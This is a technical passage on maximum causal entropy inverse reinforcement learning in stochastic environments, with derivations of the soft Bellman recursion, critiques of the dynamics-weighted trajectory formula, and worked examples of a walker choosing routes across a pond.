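Writers on the subject often describe the fault of MaxEnt IRL in stochastic problems differently, as a reward for randomness. This is a separate error, and it arises from a different optimisation. Suppose an observer considers only distributions that some policy can produce under the true dynamics, and among those that match the features picks the one with the highest trajectory entropy. This procedure cannot give the agent control over chance. But the entropy of a trajectory from a fixed start now includes the transition term that was zero in midwinter:

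H(τ) = E[Σ H(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)] + E[Σ H(aₜ|sₜ)]

The first term here is the transition term and the second is the causal entropy. The agent can't change how uncertain an action's outcome is, but it can raise the total by choosing actions with uncertain outcomes. Osa and colleagues call the transition part "bonus entropy" and warn that it can produce policies that simply head for the most random parts of the state space.

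For given reward weights, maximising expected reward plus trajectory entropy is the same as maximising expected reward plus action entropy after adding a bonus to each reward:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + H(T(·|s,a))

For the shortcut, the bonus is the entropy of a coin toss, log 2. If p is the probability of taking the shortcut, the observer's problem is to maximise

p(−49.5 + log 2) + (1 − p) × 1 + H(p)

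where H(p) is the entropy of the choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives odds of exp(−50.5 + log 2), or 2 × exp(−50.5). The bonus doubles the odds of the shortcut. With a penalty of 100 that makes no practical difference, but with a mild penalty it can reverse the preference. The following table shows the probability of the shortcut as the unlucky outcome gets worse:

| Value of the unlucky outcome | Dynamics-weighted formula | Trajectory entropy, true dynamics | Averaging agent |
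|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| −100 | 0.33 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10⁻²² |

In the top row, both outcomes are equally good, so the dynamics-weighted formula agrees with the averaging agent. Maximising trajectory entropy still makes the shortcut twice as likely as the alternative. In the bottom rows, maximising trajectory entropy is closer to the averaging agent, because the entropy bonus stays at log 2 and soon becomes negligible as the unlucky outcome gets worse. The dynamics-weighted formula never gives the shortcut a probability below 1/3, however bad that outcome is.

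The bonus also depends on how finely the observer records what happens. If the observer records which of 1,000 equally likely crack patterns appeared under the walker, and the pattern affects nothing else, this adds log 1,000 to the entropy of crossing the ice and multiplies the odds of crossing by 1,000. The dynamics-weighted formula doesn't have this problem, because 1,000 trajectories with a transition factor of 1/1,000 each have the same total weight as one trajectory with a factor of 1.

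### A derivation without the approximation

Snoswell and colleagues regarded the 2008 argument for random transitions as heuristic and replaced it with an exact one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

KL(P‖q) = Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/q(τ))

For the reference q, they took the product of the transition probabilities along each trajectory (times the start-state probability), without any policy factors. They then looked for the distribution P with the smallest divergence from q, subject to P matching the demonstrated features, adding up to 1 and having no negative values. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

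log P(τ) − log q(τ) + 1 − w · φ(τ) − ν = 0

so P(τ) is proportional to q(τ) exp(w · φ(τ)), which is the dynamics-weighted formula. The argument doesn't assume that randomness has a limited effect or that any partition function is constant. It also connects the model to relative entropy IRL, a method whose reference distribution includes a baseline policy. When all trajectories have the same length, the dynamics-weighted formula is the special case in which the baseline policy chooses actions uniformly at random.

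This shows where the formula comes from, but not whether an agent could behave that way. None of the constraints requires P to keep the true transition probabilities. In the two-route example, a distribution with probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and almost 0 satisfies every constraint if the demonstrations have the same feature averages as that distribution, but no policy produces it. Snoswell and colleagues interpret P as a non-stationary policy, one that can vary with the time step. That doesn't help here, because the agent makes only one real decision and the transition probabilities after it are wrong. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) also objects that optimising over whole paths may give a solution that doesn't factor into a policy and the given dynamics.

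Splitting the divergence into steps shows which constraint is missing. For any distribution P with the correct start state,

KL(P‖q) = E[Σ log P(aₜ|past)] + E[Σ KL(P(·|past,aₜ) ‖ T(·|sₜ,aₜ))]

where "past" means the states and actions so far, including the current state. The first term is the negative of the causal entropy. The second is a penalty for changing the dynamics, and because it is finite, the optimisation accepts it whenever the gain in reward is large enough. In the two-route example, making the shortcut always succeed costs log 2 each time the agent takes it, or 0.23 on average. In exchange, the expected reward rises by 16.8. If one requires the transitions to be the true ones, the second term vanishes, and minimising the divergence becomes the same as maximising causal entropy. The KL objective was therefore suitable all along, and the error lies in optimising it over distributions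 that no policy can produce.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had already used the same reference distribution, with a different result, in an earlier paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. They described their 2008 treatment of random transitions as approximate and offered an exact one based on entropy relative to the uncontrolled dynamics. Their recursion averages over next states inside the exponent, as it should when the true transitions are fixed. The printed version averages Z, but it must average log Z to reduce to their own formula when transitions are deterministic. With that correction, it is the same recursion as in the 2010 method.

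### What the formula does describe

The dynamics-weighted formula correctly describes which trajectories remain after random behavior is filtered by reward. Levine derives it by giving each step a yes-or-no variable, which marks the step as "optimal" with probability exp(r(s,a)), and then asking which trajectories are likely given that every step was optimal. This is equivalent to letting an agent act at random and keeping each run with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)). Suppose an agent in the two-route example picks a route by tossing a coin, 100 times. It takes the safe route about 50 times, and the shortcut succeeds about 25 times and fails about 25 times. Deleting the failures and keeping the other runs at equal rates leaves two safe runs for every successful shortcut, which matches the formula's probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

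The formula may therefore suit a set of demonstrations from which someone has removed the unlucky runs. It is the wrong model for an unfiltered record of an agent's behaviour, because the agent had to choose its actions before it knew whether a run would succeed. Levine notes that the model is often poorly suited to stochastic dynamics, and uses variational inference, an approximate method, to derive the soft Bellman recursion instead.

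Some recent work omits such a warning. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) defines a demonstrator whose policy maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions, in an environment with general transition probabilities. It then gives the dynamics-weighted formula as the likelihood of that demonstrator's trajectories. The formula matches the policy when transitions are deterministic, but in the two-route example the policy takes the shortcut with probability of about 10⁻²², while the formula gives 1/3. The paper's method infers which goal a demonstrator was pursuing, and its expression for the probability of each goal includes Z. The method fits an approximation to those probabilities instead of computing Z, so the mismatch does not necessarily affect the experimental results.

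## What is causal entropy, and what policy maximises it?

The dynamics-weighted formula goes wrong because it makes actions depend on later outcomes. Maximum causal entropy IRL excludes that dependence by how it defines the probability of a sequence of actions.

### Conditioning only on the past

Let S be the sequence of states in a run and A the sequence of actions. By the chain rule, the ordinary conditional probability of the actions given the states is

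P(A|S) = ∏ P(aₜ | all states, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

Each factor uses the whole record of states, including those that come after the action. The causally conditioned probability uses only the states up to the moment of the action:

P(A‖S) = ∏ P(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

This double bar is unrelated to the one in the KL divergence. Ziebart and colleagues took the definition of causal entropy from Gerhard Kramer's 1998 thesis on communication channels with feedback. It belongs to the theory of directed information, which James Massey had developed to describe how one sequence influences another over time.

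Suppose that in March the walker takes the ice on half of all trips and each path on a quarter. An observer who knows only that the walker is at the gate gives the ice a probability of 1/2, and only this probability describes how the walker decides. If the observer also knows the next state, the probability of the ice becomes 1 if that state is the water and 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, if it is the hut.

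Causal entropy is the average of −log P(A‖S), which is a sum over decisions:

H(A‖S) = Σ H(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

For the March walker, the causal entropy is 1.5 bits and the ordinary conditional entropy is about 1.39 bits. Extra information cannot raise entropy on average, so the conditional entropy is never larger than the causal entropy. The conditional entropy can also be useless as an objective. On a road map where every turning leads to a different junction, the list of junctions determines every turning, so the conditional entropy is zero whether the driver tosses a coin at each corner or never varies.

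Causal conditioning also separates the agent from the environment. Any joint distribution of states and actions factors into

P(A,S) = P(A‖S) × P(S‖A)

where P(S‖A) conditions each state on earlier states and actions. In an MDP, P(A‖S) collects the policy factors of a trajectory's probability, and P(S‖A) the start and transition factors. The method estimates the first and takes the second as given.

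The unknown process can be something other than the agent. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the general task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* reverses the roles and estimates how a system responds to actions. The definition also works for an agent who sees only part of the state. For a mechanic diagnosing a car, the 2010 paper conditions each action on the test results so far, not on the hidden condition of the parts.

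### The constrained problem

With N decisions and known transition probabilities, the problem is

maximise H(A‖S)

subject to E[Σ φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = μ̂, and Σₐ πₜ(a|s) = 1 for every state s and decision t

The expectation is over trajectories that the policy produces under the true transition probabilities. The optimisation can change the policy but not these probabilities. As in the deterministic case, policies that depend only on the current state and time step are enough.

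To solve the problem, form a Lagrangian, with a list of multipliers w for the features and a multiplier νₜ(s) for each sum of action probabilities. As a shorthand, write r(s,a) for w · φ(s,a). Also let ρₜ(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at decision t. Apart from the νₜ(s) term, the part of the Lagrangian that depends on the action probabilities in s at t is

ρₜ(s) Σₐ πₜ(a|s) [r(s,a) − log πₜ(a|s) + Fₜ(s,a)]

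where Fₜ(s,a) is the expected total of r − log π over all later decisions, once the agent has taken a in s. Changing πₜ(a|s) doesn't change Fₜ(s,a), which depends only on later choices. Setting the derivative with respect to πₜ(a|s) to zero gives

ρₜ(s) [r(s,a) − log πₜ(a|s) − 1 + Fₜ(s,a)] + νₜ(s) = 0

Dividing by ρₜ(s) and rearranging,

log πₜ(a|s) = r(s,a) + Fₜ(s,a) − 1 + νₜ(s)/ρₜ(s)

The last two terms are the same for every action in s. Call their sum −Vₜ(s), and write Qₜ(s,a) for r(s,a) + Fₜ(s,a). Then

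πₜ(a|s) = exp(Qₜ(s,a) − Vₜ(s))

and since the probabilities must add up to 1, Vₜ(s) is the logarithm of Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s,a)).

It remains to find Fₜ(s,a) without listing every future trajectory. At the next decision, in some state s′, the expected total of r − log π from there on is the average of Q − log π over actions. But log π equals Q − V, so Q − log π equals V whichever action the agent takes. The expected total from s′ onwards is therefore Vₜ₊₁(s′), and averaging over the possible next states completes the soft Bellman recursion:

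Qₜ(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s,a))

with V equal to 0 after the last decision.

A zero derivative does not by itself guarantee a maximum. Here a short identity supplies the guarantee. For any choice of action probabilities p in state s, with later behaviour already optimal,

Σₐ p(a) [Qₜ(s,a) − log p(a)] = Vₜ(s) − KL(p‖πₜ(·|s))

The divergence is zero only when p equals the soft-optimal probabilities, so any other choice of p lowers the total. If we apply this argument to the last decision and work backwards, we find that the soft-optimal policy is the best response to w at every step.

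### What the multipliers mean

For fixed w, the policy maximises the expected reward r = w · φ(s,a) plus causal entropy, which acts as a bonus for varying its actions. Gleave and Toyer say that interpreting the multipliers as reward weights is "(somewhat) justified" because the recursion resembles the ordinary Bellman equation.

The multipliers also have a meaning that doesn't involve an agent's goals. Each weight measures how fast the largest achievable causal entropy falls as the required average of its feature rises. A weight of zero means that the constraint doesn't lower the achievable entropy, because the policy with the most causal entropy under the other constraints already has the demonstrated average. A feature can therefore get a weight of zero because the demonstrator ignores it, or because the demonstrator's preference for it can't be detected with the model's features.

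### Where the average goes

The value calculation takes the logarithm of the sum of exponentials over actions only. Outside that logarithm, it averages over next states, weighted by their probabilities, so an unlikely but high-value outcome can no longer dominate.

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials over n numbers lies between their maximum and their maximum plus log n. With n actions in each state, the soft value of a state therefore exceeds the optimal value by at most log n per remaining decision. When all rewards are multiplied by a large factor, this margin becomes negligible by comparison, and the recursion approaches value iteration, the standard method for finding an optimal policy. An agent with large rewards is both consistent and neutral towards risk, a combination that the dynamics-weighted formula could not produce.

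The same recursion works for continuous actions, with an integral in place of the sum. Ziebart and colleagues give a closed form for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards. The values stay quadratic, so each step of the recursion is a matrix calculation. The noise adds only a constant to the values, so it doesn't change the policy.

### The algorithm

Fitting follows the same cycle as in the deterministic case, with two changes. The backward pass uses the soft Bellman recursion, and the forward pass computes the probability of being in each state using the transition probabilities as well as the action probabilities. The gradient is still the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected ones. Each round adds the gradient, multiplied by the step size, to w, until the two totals match.

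With |S| states and |A| actions, each pass takes on the order of N|S|²|A| operations if every state can follow every other. When each action has at most b possible outcomes, the number falls to N|S||A|b. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, four outcomes per action and 100 decisions, that is about 26 million operations instead of 107 billion. Each gradient step repeats both passes to solve a new planning problem.

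For larger problems even this is too slow. *Approximate MaxEnt Inverse Optimal Control and Its Application for Mental Simulation* (Huang, Farahmand and colleagues, 2015) replaces the backward pass with regressions that estimate Q from sampled transitions, and the forward pass with simulated trajectories. It uses this method to model people's reactions to each other from video, with a state of 819 image measurements of a person's pose. The simulation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories, whatever the dimension of the state, though the regression error generally depends on that dimension.

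### A worked run

In a small example that the reader can check by hand, a walker in the water can either wade on to the hut, which takes ten minutes, or climb out and follow the shore, which takes 20. Only the ice has a random outcome. The features are time, in units of ten minutes, and number of soakings. If the demonstrator takes the ice on half of all trips and, when wet, wades on four times in five, the demonstrated averages are 1.62 units of time and 0.1 soakings.

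Start with both weights at zero. In the water, the two actions have Q = 0, so V(water) = log 2, or 0.693. At the gate, each path has Q = 0 and the ice has

Q(gate, ice) = 0 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.139

The probability of taking the ice is exp(0.139)/(2 + exp(0.139)), or about 0.365. It is above 1/3 because one crossing in five leads to another choice, and causal entropy includes the uncertainty of that choice.

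In the forward pass, the walker reaches the water with probability 0.365 × 0.2 = 0.073. The expected time is 1.745 and the expected number of soakings is 0.073. The gradient is therefore −0.125 for time and +0.027 for soakings. With a step size of 1, these become the new weights:

| | Time weight | Soaking weight | Takes the ice | Wades on when wet | Expected time | Expected soakings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
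| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.365 | 0.50 | 1.745 | 0.073 |
| After one step | −0.125 | +0.027 | 0.387 | 0.53 | 1.727 | 0.077 |
| Solution | −1.386 | −2.303 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 1.620 | 0.100 |

The soaking weight first moves in the wrong direction, toward rewarding falls into the water, because the starting policy crosses the ice too rarely. Later steps reverse this. Progress is slow because only the walker's choice in the water distinguishes the penalty for time from the penalty for a soaking, and the walker reaches the water on just one trip in ten.

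At the solution, the exponentials are round numbers. A unit of time multiplies a weight by 1/4 and a soaking by 1/10, so exp(V(water)) = (1/4 + 1/16)/10 = 1/32, and V(water) is −3.466. For the ice,

Q(gate, ice) = −1.386 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3.466) = −2.079

The ice has an exponential of 1/8. Each of the two paths takes two units of time and has an exponential of 1/16, so the ice gets half the probability. A soaking is as bad as a delay of about 16.6 minutes.

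Under the dynamics-weighted formula with the same weights, the walker would cross the ice on 62% of trips, and only one crossing in 129 would end in the water.

### Is the problem convex?

In a convex problem, any local optimum is global, and the Lagrangian method is reliable under mild conditions. Ziebart and colleagues describe the maximum causal entropy problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer write that it is "not convex in general". Both are right because they formulate the problem in different variables.

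Gleave and Toyer optimise over the action probabilities at each step. The probability of a trajectory is a product of these variables, so the expected features are not linear in them. Suppose the only constraint is that trips average 16 minutes. One walker meets it by crossing the ice on half of all trips and always wading on when wet. Another meets it by crossing on two-thirds of trips and always following the shore when wet. Averaging their probabilities step by step gives a walker who crosses on 7/12 of trips, wades on half the time when wet, and averages about 15.92 minutes. The midpoint of two permitted policies breaks the constraint, so the permitted set isn't convex.

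The 2010 paper optimises over the causally conditioned distribution P(A‖S), with one number for each pair of state and action sequences. Since P(S‖A) is fixed, expected features are linear in these numbers and causal entropy is concave in them. Averaging the two walkers this way is equivalent to tossing a coin before each trip to decide which one to imitate. The average time is exactly 16 minutes. The combined walker wades on with probability 3/7 rather than 1/2, because the second walker falls in more often.

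That form has far too many variables to compute with. Occupancy measures give a compact alternative. Let xₜ(s,a) be the probability of being in state s at decision t and taking action a. These numbers must satisfy linear balance equations:

Σₐ xₜ₊₁(s′,a) = Σₛ,ₐ T(s′|s,a) xₜ(s,a)

Expected features are linear in x, and the causal entropy, −Σ xₜ(s,a) log(xₜ(s,a)/Σ_b xₜ(s,b)), is concave. Dividing xₜ(s,a) by its sum over actions recovers the policy. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2024) uses an infinite-horizon version for games in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of a large population. It shows that the problem is non-convex in policies but convex in occupancy measures, and that it has no duality gap, so the Lagrangian method reaches the true optimum.

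The choice of variables matters less for the algorithm than the disagreement suggests. Let g(w) be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. For each policy the Lagrangian is linear in w, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so gradient steps on w cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. Suppose these steps reach weights at which the soft-optimal policy matches the features. The feature term in the Lagrangian is zero for every policy that matches them, so each such policy's causal entropy equals its Lagrangian. The soft-optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at these weights, so no matching policy has higher causal entropy. This proof does not require convexity in the policy.

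However, such weights may not exist. Ziebart and colleagues require that some policy can produce the feature averages, and that the solution gives every action a positive probability. Real records can violate the first condition through luck. Suppose the walker crosses the ice on 20 of 40 trips, and it breaks only twice, with the walker wading on each time. The record averages 15.5 minutes and 0.05 soakings per trip. If the ice really breaks one time in five, no policy can match both averages, and the weights grow without limit. One remedy is to take only the actions from the record and compute their outcomes from the known transition probabilities. Another is to allow a small error in the match.

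### A guarantee against the worst case

The maximum entropy principle has a defence in terms of prediction against an adversary. Ziebart and colleagues extended it to sequential decisions, and Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, uses it to justify being as uncertain as the constraints allow. A predictor chooses probabilities Q(A‖S) for the actions, using at each step only what has already happened. An adversary then chooses the true behaviour P from everything that matches the features under the known dynamics. The predictor's loss is

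E_P[−log Q(A‖S)]

The theorem states that the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the largest loss the adversary can cause. (The 2010 paper prints the formula without its minus sign. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, print the correct sign in their more general version.)

The usual proof swaps the order of the two players. If the adversary chose its behaviour P first, the predictor's best reply would be to predict P itself, and the loss would be the causal entropy of P. The adversary would therefore choose the behaviour with the highest causal entropy. By a minimax theorem, the result is the same when the predictor goes first. Mai and colleagues use this proof. Swapping the order requires a convex set of possible behaviours, so the proof works for whole distributions but not directly for action probabilities at each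 step.

The soft Bellman recursion gives a more direct proof. The loss on one action is Vₜ(sₜ) − Qₜ(sₜ,aₜ). When one adds these up along a run and averages over the true transitions, every V cancels except the first, which leaves

expected loss = V₀(s₀) − w · μ̂

The expected loss is the same for every demonstrator whose features match. In the worked run it is −1.386 + 2.476, or about 1.09, whether the walker never enters the field or never enters the woods. Any other predictor does worse against at least one permitted walker, the soft-optimal one. If the predictor instead assigned probability 0.40 to the woods and 0.10 to the field, a walker who always chose the field when avoiding the ice would raise the expected loss to about 1.55.

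The guarantee requires the true feature averages, the true transition probabilities and a demonstrator who faces the same dynamics. It applies to average log-loss over the permitted behaviours, and someone with good reason to expect a particular habit may predict better. It also doesn't establish that w resembles the demonstrator's own goals. Ziebart and colleagues note that maximising joint or conditional entropy and then summing over future states does not give the same guarantee.

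### The nearest policy to the dynamics-weighted formula

For given weights, the soft-optimal policy is also the closest one to the dynamics-weighted distribution, if closeness means KL divergence and the true dynamics must hold. Let D be the dynamics-weighted distribution and P the distribution that some policy produces from the same start state. The transition probabilities appear in both and cancel in the ratio P(τ)/D(τ), so

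KL(P‖D) = log Z − (E[R(τ)] + H(A‖S))

Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising expected reward plus causal entropy. Levine's variational derivation uses this calculation. The minimum divergence is log Z − V₀(s₀), which is about 0.27 in the worked run.

Reversing the order of the two distributions and minimising KL(D‖P) over policies gives the action probabilities of the dynamics-weighted formula, which put the walker on the ice on 62% of trips. This objective averages over trips drawn from the formula's own distribution, in which the ice almost never breaks, so it barely penalises the policy for the risk of a break.

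### Problems without a fixed end

Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, extended the method to discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018) published a journal version under the same title. The objective discounts both the features and the entropy of each action by γᵗ. Its solution is stationary, meaning that the action probabilities no longer depend on the time step, and the recursion becomes a pair of equations that Q and V must satisfy:

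Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a))

These equations can be solved by starting from any V and applying them repeatedly. Taking the logarithm of a sum of exponentials never increases the largest difference between two sets of values, so each round multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error at least a hundredfold.

These equations have a finite solution even for the driver at the junction with two loops, where the partition function was infinite with a reward of −0.5 per loop. With γ = 0.9, V = log(1 + 2 exp(−0.5 + 0.9V)) gives V ≈ 2.66, and the driver leaves with probability about 0.07 on each visit. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, a 2016 paper on imitation without an explicit reward, uses this discounted form of maximum causal entropy IRL.

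Anahtarci and colleagues go further and argue that an infinite horizon rules out using the probabilities of whole paths, because the distribution over them is ill-defined. More exactly, a policy does define this distribution, but a single infinite path usually has probability zero and the total undiscounted entropy is usually infinite. Discounted occupancy measures avoid both problems.

A long-running process may have no natural discount factor. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, match long-run averages of the features and maximise the average causal entropy per step. For a single agent, the corresponding recursion is

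c + V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s,a) + Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′))

where c is the long-run average of reward plus entropy. Adding a constant to every V leaves the equation true, and without γ repeated application no longer has to shrink the error. Alkır and colleagues assume that part of every transition is the same whatever the current state and action, and subtract that shared part. The remaining probabilities add up to less than 1, which has the same effect as a discount factor. They also assume that every policy settles into a unique long-run pattern of visits. This criterion suits a queue or a thermostat better than the pond, where every walker ends up waiting at the hut and the long-run averages are the same for every route.

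Mai and colleagues changed the entropy instead of the horizon. In a simple case of their generalised version, each state has a positive weight κ(s) on the uncertainty of the choice made there, and the value becomes

V(s) = κ(s) log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/κ(s))

Setting κ to 1 everywhere gives the usual method. The generalised model was motivated by overlapping routes, which the usual method counts as fully separate. As κ falls towards zero at the point where two such routes split, the model approaches the probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 that the 2008 paper had criticised as label bias. Whether these are better than the usual method's probabilities depends on whether drivers regard two nearly identical routes as separate options, and the generalised model can estimate κ from the data along with the reward. Its worst-case guarantee applies to a log-loss weighted by κ, so it is a weaker guarantee about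 ordinary prediction error than the original theorem.

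## How does the likelihood of the demonstrations change?

The likelihood of a reward is the probability that the model gives the recorded demonstrations under that reward. In MaxEnt IRL it depends on each trajectory's total reward and a partition function. MCE IRL gives a probability to each action instead, so the log-likelihood of a trajectory is

log P(τ) = log P₀(s₀) + Σ log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) + Σ log πₜ(aₜ|sₜ)

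Only the last sum depends on the reward, so an observer comparing rewards can drop the other terms. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the last sum the causal log-likelihood.

The transition probabilities still affect the estimate, because the soft Bellman recursion uses them to compute the policy. Suppose someone takes a shortcut on 40% of trips and a safe route on the rest. The shortcut fails with probability q, in which case it is worse than the safe route by an unknown amount d, and otherwise the two are equally good. The log odds of taking the shortcut are then −qd, so qd must equal log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. An observer who thinks the shortcut fails half the time infers a loss of 0.81, while one who thinks it fails one time in five infers a loss of 2.03, and both explanations fit the recorded actions equally well.

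### Taking luck out of the record

For now, assume no discounting. The soft-optimal policy and the soft Bellman recursion together give the log probability of one action:

log πₜ(aₜ|sₜ) = r(sₜ,aₜ) + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)|sₜ,aₜ] − Vₜ(sₜ)

The expectation covers every state that could have followed the action, but the record contains only the state that did. Adding and subtracting the value of that state gives

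log πₜ(aₜ|sₜ) = r(sₜ,aₜ) + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ) − {Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)|sₜ,aₜ]}

In the sum over a trajectory, each V outside the braces cancels against the next one. Only the first remains, since V is zero after the last decision:

Σ log πₜ(aₜ|sₜ) = R(τ) − V₀(s₀) − Σ {Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)|sₜ,aₜ]}

The term in braces measures luck. It is positive when the next state is better than the action's average outcome and negative when it is worse. Subtracting it means the demonstrator gets no credit for good luck or blame for bad luck.

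The fitted weights from the worked run at the pond, where V₀(gate) is −1.39, show the effect:

| Trajectory | Total reward | Luck | Log-likelihood of the actions | Probability of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woods | −2.77 | 0 | −1.39 | 0.25 |
| Ice, stays dry | −1.39 | +0.69 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Ice, gets wet, wades on | −5.08 | −2.77 | −0.92 | 0.40 |
| Ice, gets wet, follows the shore | −6.46 | −2.77 | −2.30 | 0.10 |

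The walker who stays dry and the one who gets wet and wades on make the same choice at the gate, but their total rewards differ by 3.69. Luck accounts for 3.47, and the remaining 0.22 comes from the second walker's choice to wade, which has a probability of 0.8.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) splits ordinary returns in the same way. It treats nature as a second player who picks the next state, and defines luck as the effect of that pick on the return. For example, if two people buy lottery tickets with the same expected winnings and only one wins, the difference is luck. In that paper, the part of the return due to the agent's actions averages zero under the agent's own policy, whereas here that part is the log probability of the actions, which is never positive and whose average is the negative of the causal entropy.

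The decomposition also shows where the dynamics-weighted formula is wrong. Under the MCE model, a trajectory's probability is the product of its start probability, its transition probabilities, and exp(R(τ) − V₀(s₀) − luck). The dynamics-weighted formula has the same transition factors and exponential of reward, but it omits luck and divides by Z. Since Z is the same for every trajectory from a given start, it can't correct for luck that differs between them.

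### The step that needs determinism

When only one state can follow each action, the average value of the next state is the value of the state that actually follows:

E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)|sₜ,aₜ] = Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)  ← this step uses determinism

Every luck term is then zero. With a fixed start state, the start and transition probabilities are all 1, so

P(τ) = exp(R(τ) − V₀(s₀)) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = exp(V₀(s₀))

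This is the formula of the 2008 method. Gleave and Toyer's proof uses determinism twice, once to remove the transition factors and once to replace the average value with the actual one. In a stochastic environment, keeping the transition factors but still making the replacement gives the dynamics-weighted formula before normalisation.

### Inferring the value of a bad outcome

The example with a safe route and a shortcut shows how much the choice of likelihood can change the inferred reward. The good state is worth 1, and the shortcut misses it half the time. The value of the bad state, x, is now unknown. Suppose that 60% of demonstrations take the safe route, 20% take the shortcut and reach the good state, and 20% take the shortcut and miss it.

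Under MCE IRL, the safe route has a value of 1 and the shortcut (1 + x)/2. If p is the probability of the shortcut, the average log-likelihood of the actions is

0.6 log(1 − p) + 0.4 log p

which is highest at p = 0.4. The log odds of the shortcut must therefore satisfy

log(0.4/0.6) = (1 + x)/2 − 1 = (x − 1)/2

so x = 1 + 2 log(2/3) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

The dynamics-weighted formula gives the three outcomes weights of e, e/2 and exp(x)/2. Dividing them by e and writing y for exp(x − 1) leaves 1, 1/2 and y/2, which add up to (3 + y)/2. Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood is

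0.2 log y − log((3 + y)/2)

Setting the derivative with respect to log y to zero gives 0.2 = y/(3 + y), so y = 0.75 and x = 1 + log 0.75 = 0.71. The three weights are then 1, 0.5 and 0.375, which sum to 1.875.

| | Demonstrations | MCE IRL | Dynamics-weighted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Shortcut, lucky | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Shortcut, unlucky | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
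| Total for the shortcut | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Chance that a shortcut fails | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Inferred value of the bad state | | 0.19 | 0.71 |

Both methods match the share of trips that end badly. MCE IRL also matches the number of shortcuts and their failure rate, while the dynamics-weighted formula reaches the same share with too many shortcuts that fail too rarely. It infers a reward for failure only 0.29 below that of the good state, compared with 0.81 below for MCE IRL.

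The dynamics-weighted formula fits a more cautious demonstrator even less well. If only 10% of trips take the shortcut, and half of those fail, MCE IRL infers a loss of 4.39, while the formula infers 1.85 and predicts shortcuts on 37% of trips. Whether MCE IRL's losses of 0.81 and 4.39 are the true ones depends on whether each demonstrator chooses as the soft-optimal policy does. But the formula's failure rate of 43% is wrong in any case, because the observer knew from the start that the true rate was 50%.

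### Why the likelihood and the entropy problem agree

The soft-optimal policy came from maximising causal entropy, without any mention of likelihood. For linear rewards, the two approaches lead to the same weights. Given a state and action, luck averages zero whenever the transitions follow T, whatever policy the demonstrator uses. Averaging the log-likelihood over an unlimited supply of demonstrations from a fixed start therefore removes luck and leaves the negative of the expected loss in the worst-case guarantee:

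ℓ(w) = w · μ − V₀(s₀)

where μ is the demonstrator's true feature expectations. To differentiate V, use the fact that the derivative of a log-sum-exp is a weighted average, with the action probabilities as weights:

∇Vₜ(s) = Σₐ πₜ(a|s) ∇Qₜ(s,a)

∇Qₜ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) ∇Vₜ₊₁(s′)

Substituting the second line into the first, one decision after another, adds up the features that the policy expects to collect from s onwards. So ∇V₀(s₀) is the model's total feature expectations, and

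∇ℓ(w) = μ − E_w[Σ φ(sₜ,aₜ)]

The dual function of the entropy problem, g(w), is the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. The largest achievable sum of expected reward and causal entropy is V₀(s₀), so g(w) = V₀(s₀) − w · μ, which is the negative of the expected log-likelihood ℓ(w). Every step that lowers g therefore raises ℓ by the same amount, and ℓ is concave because g is convex.

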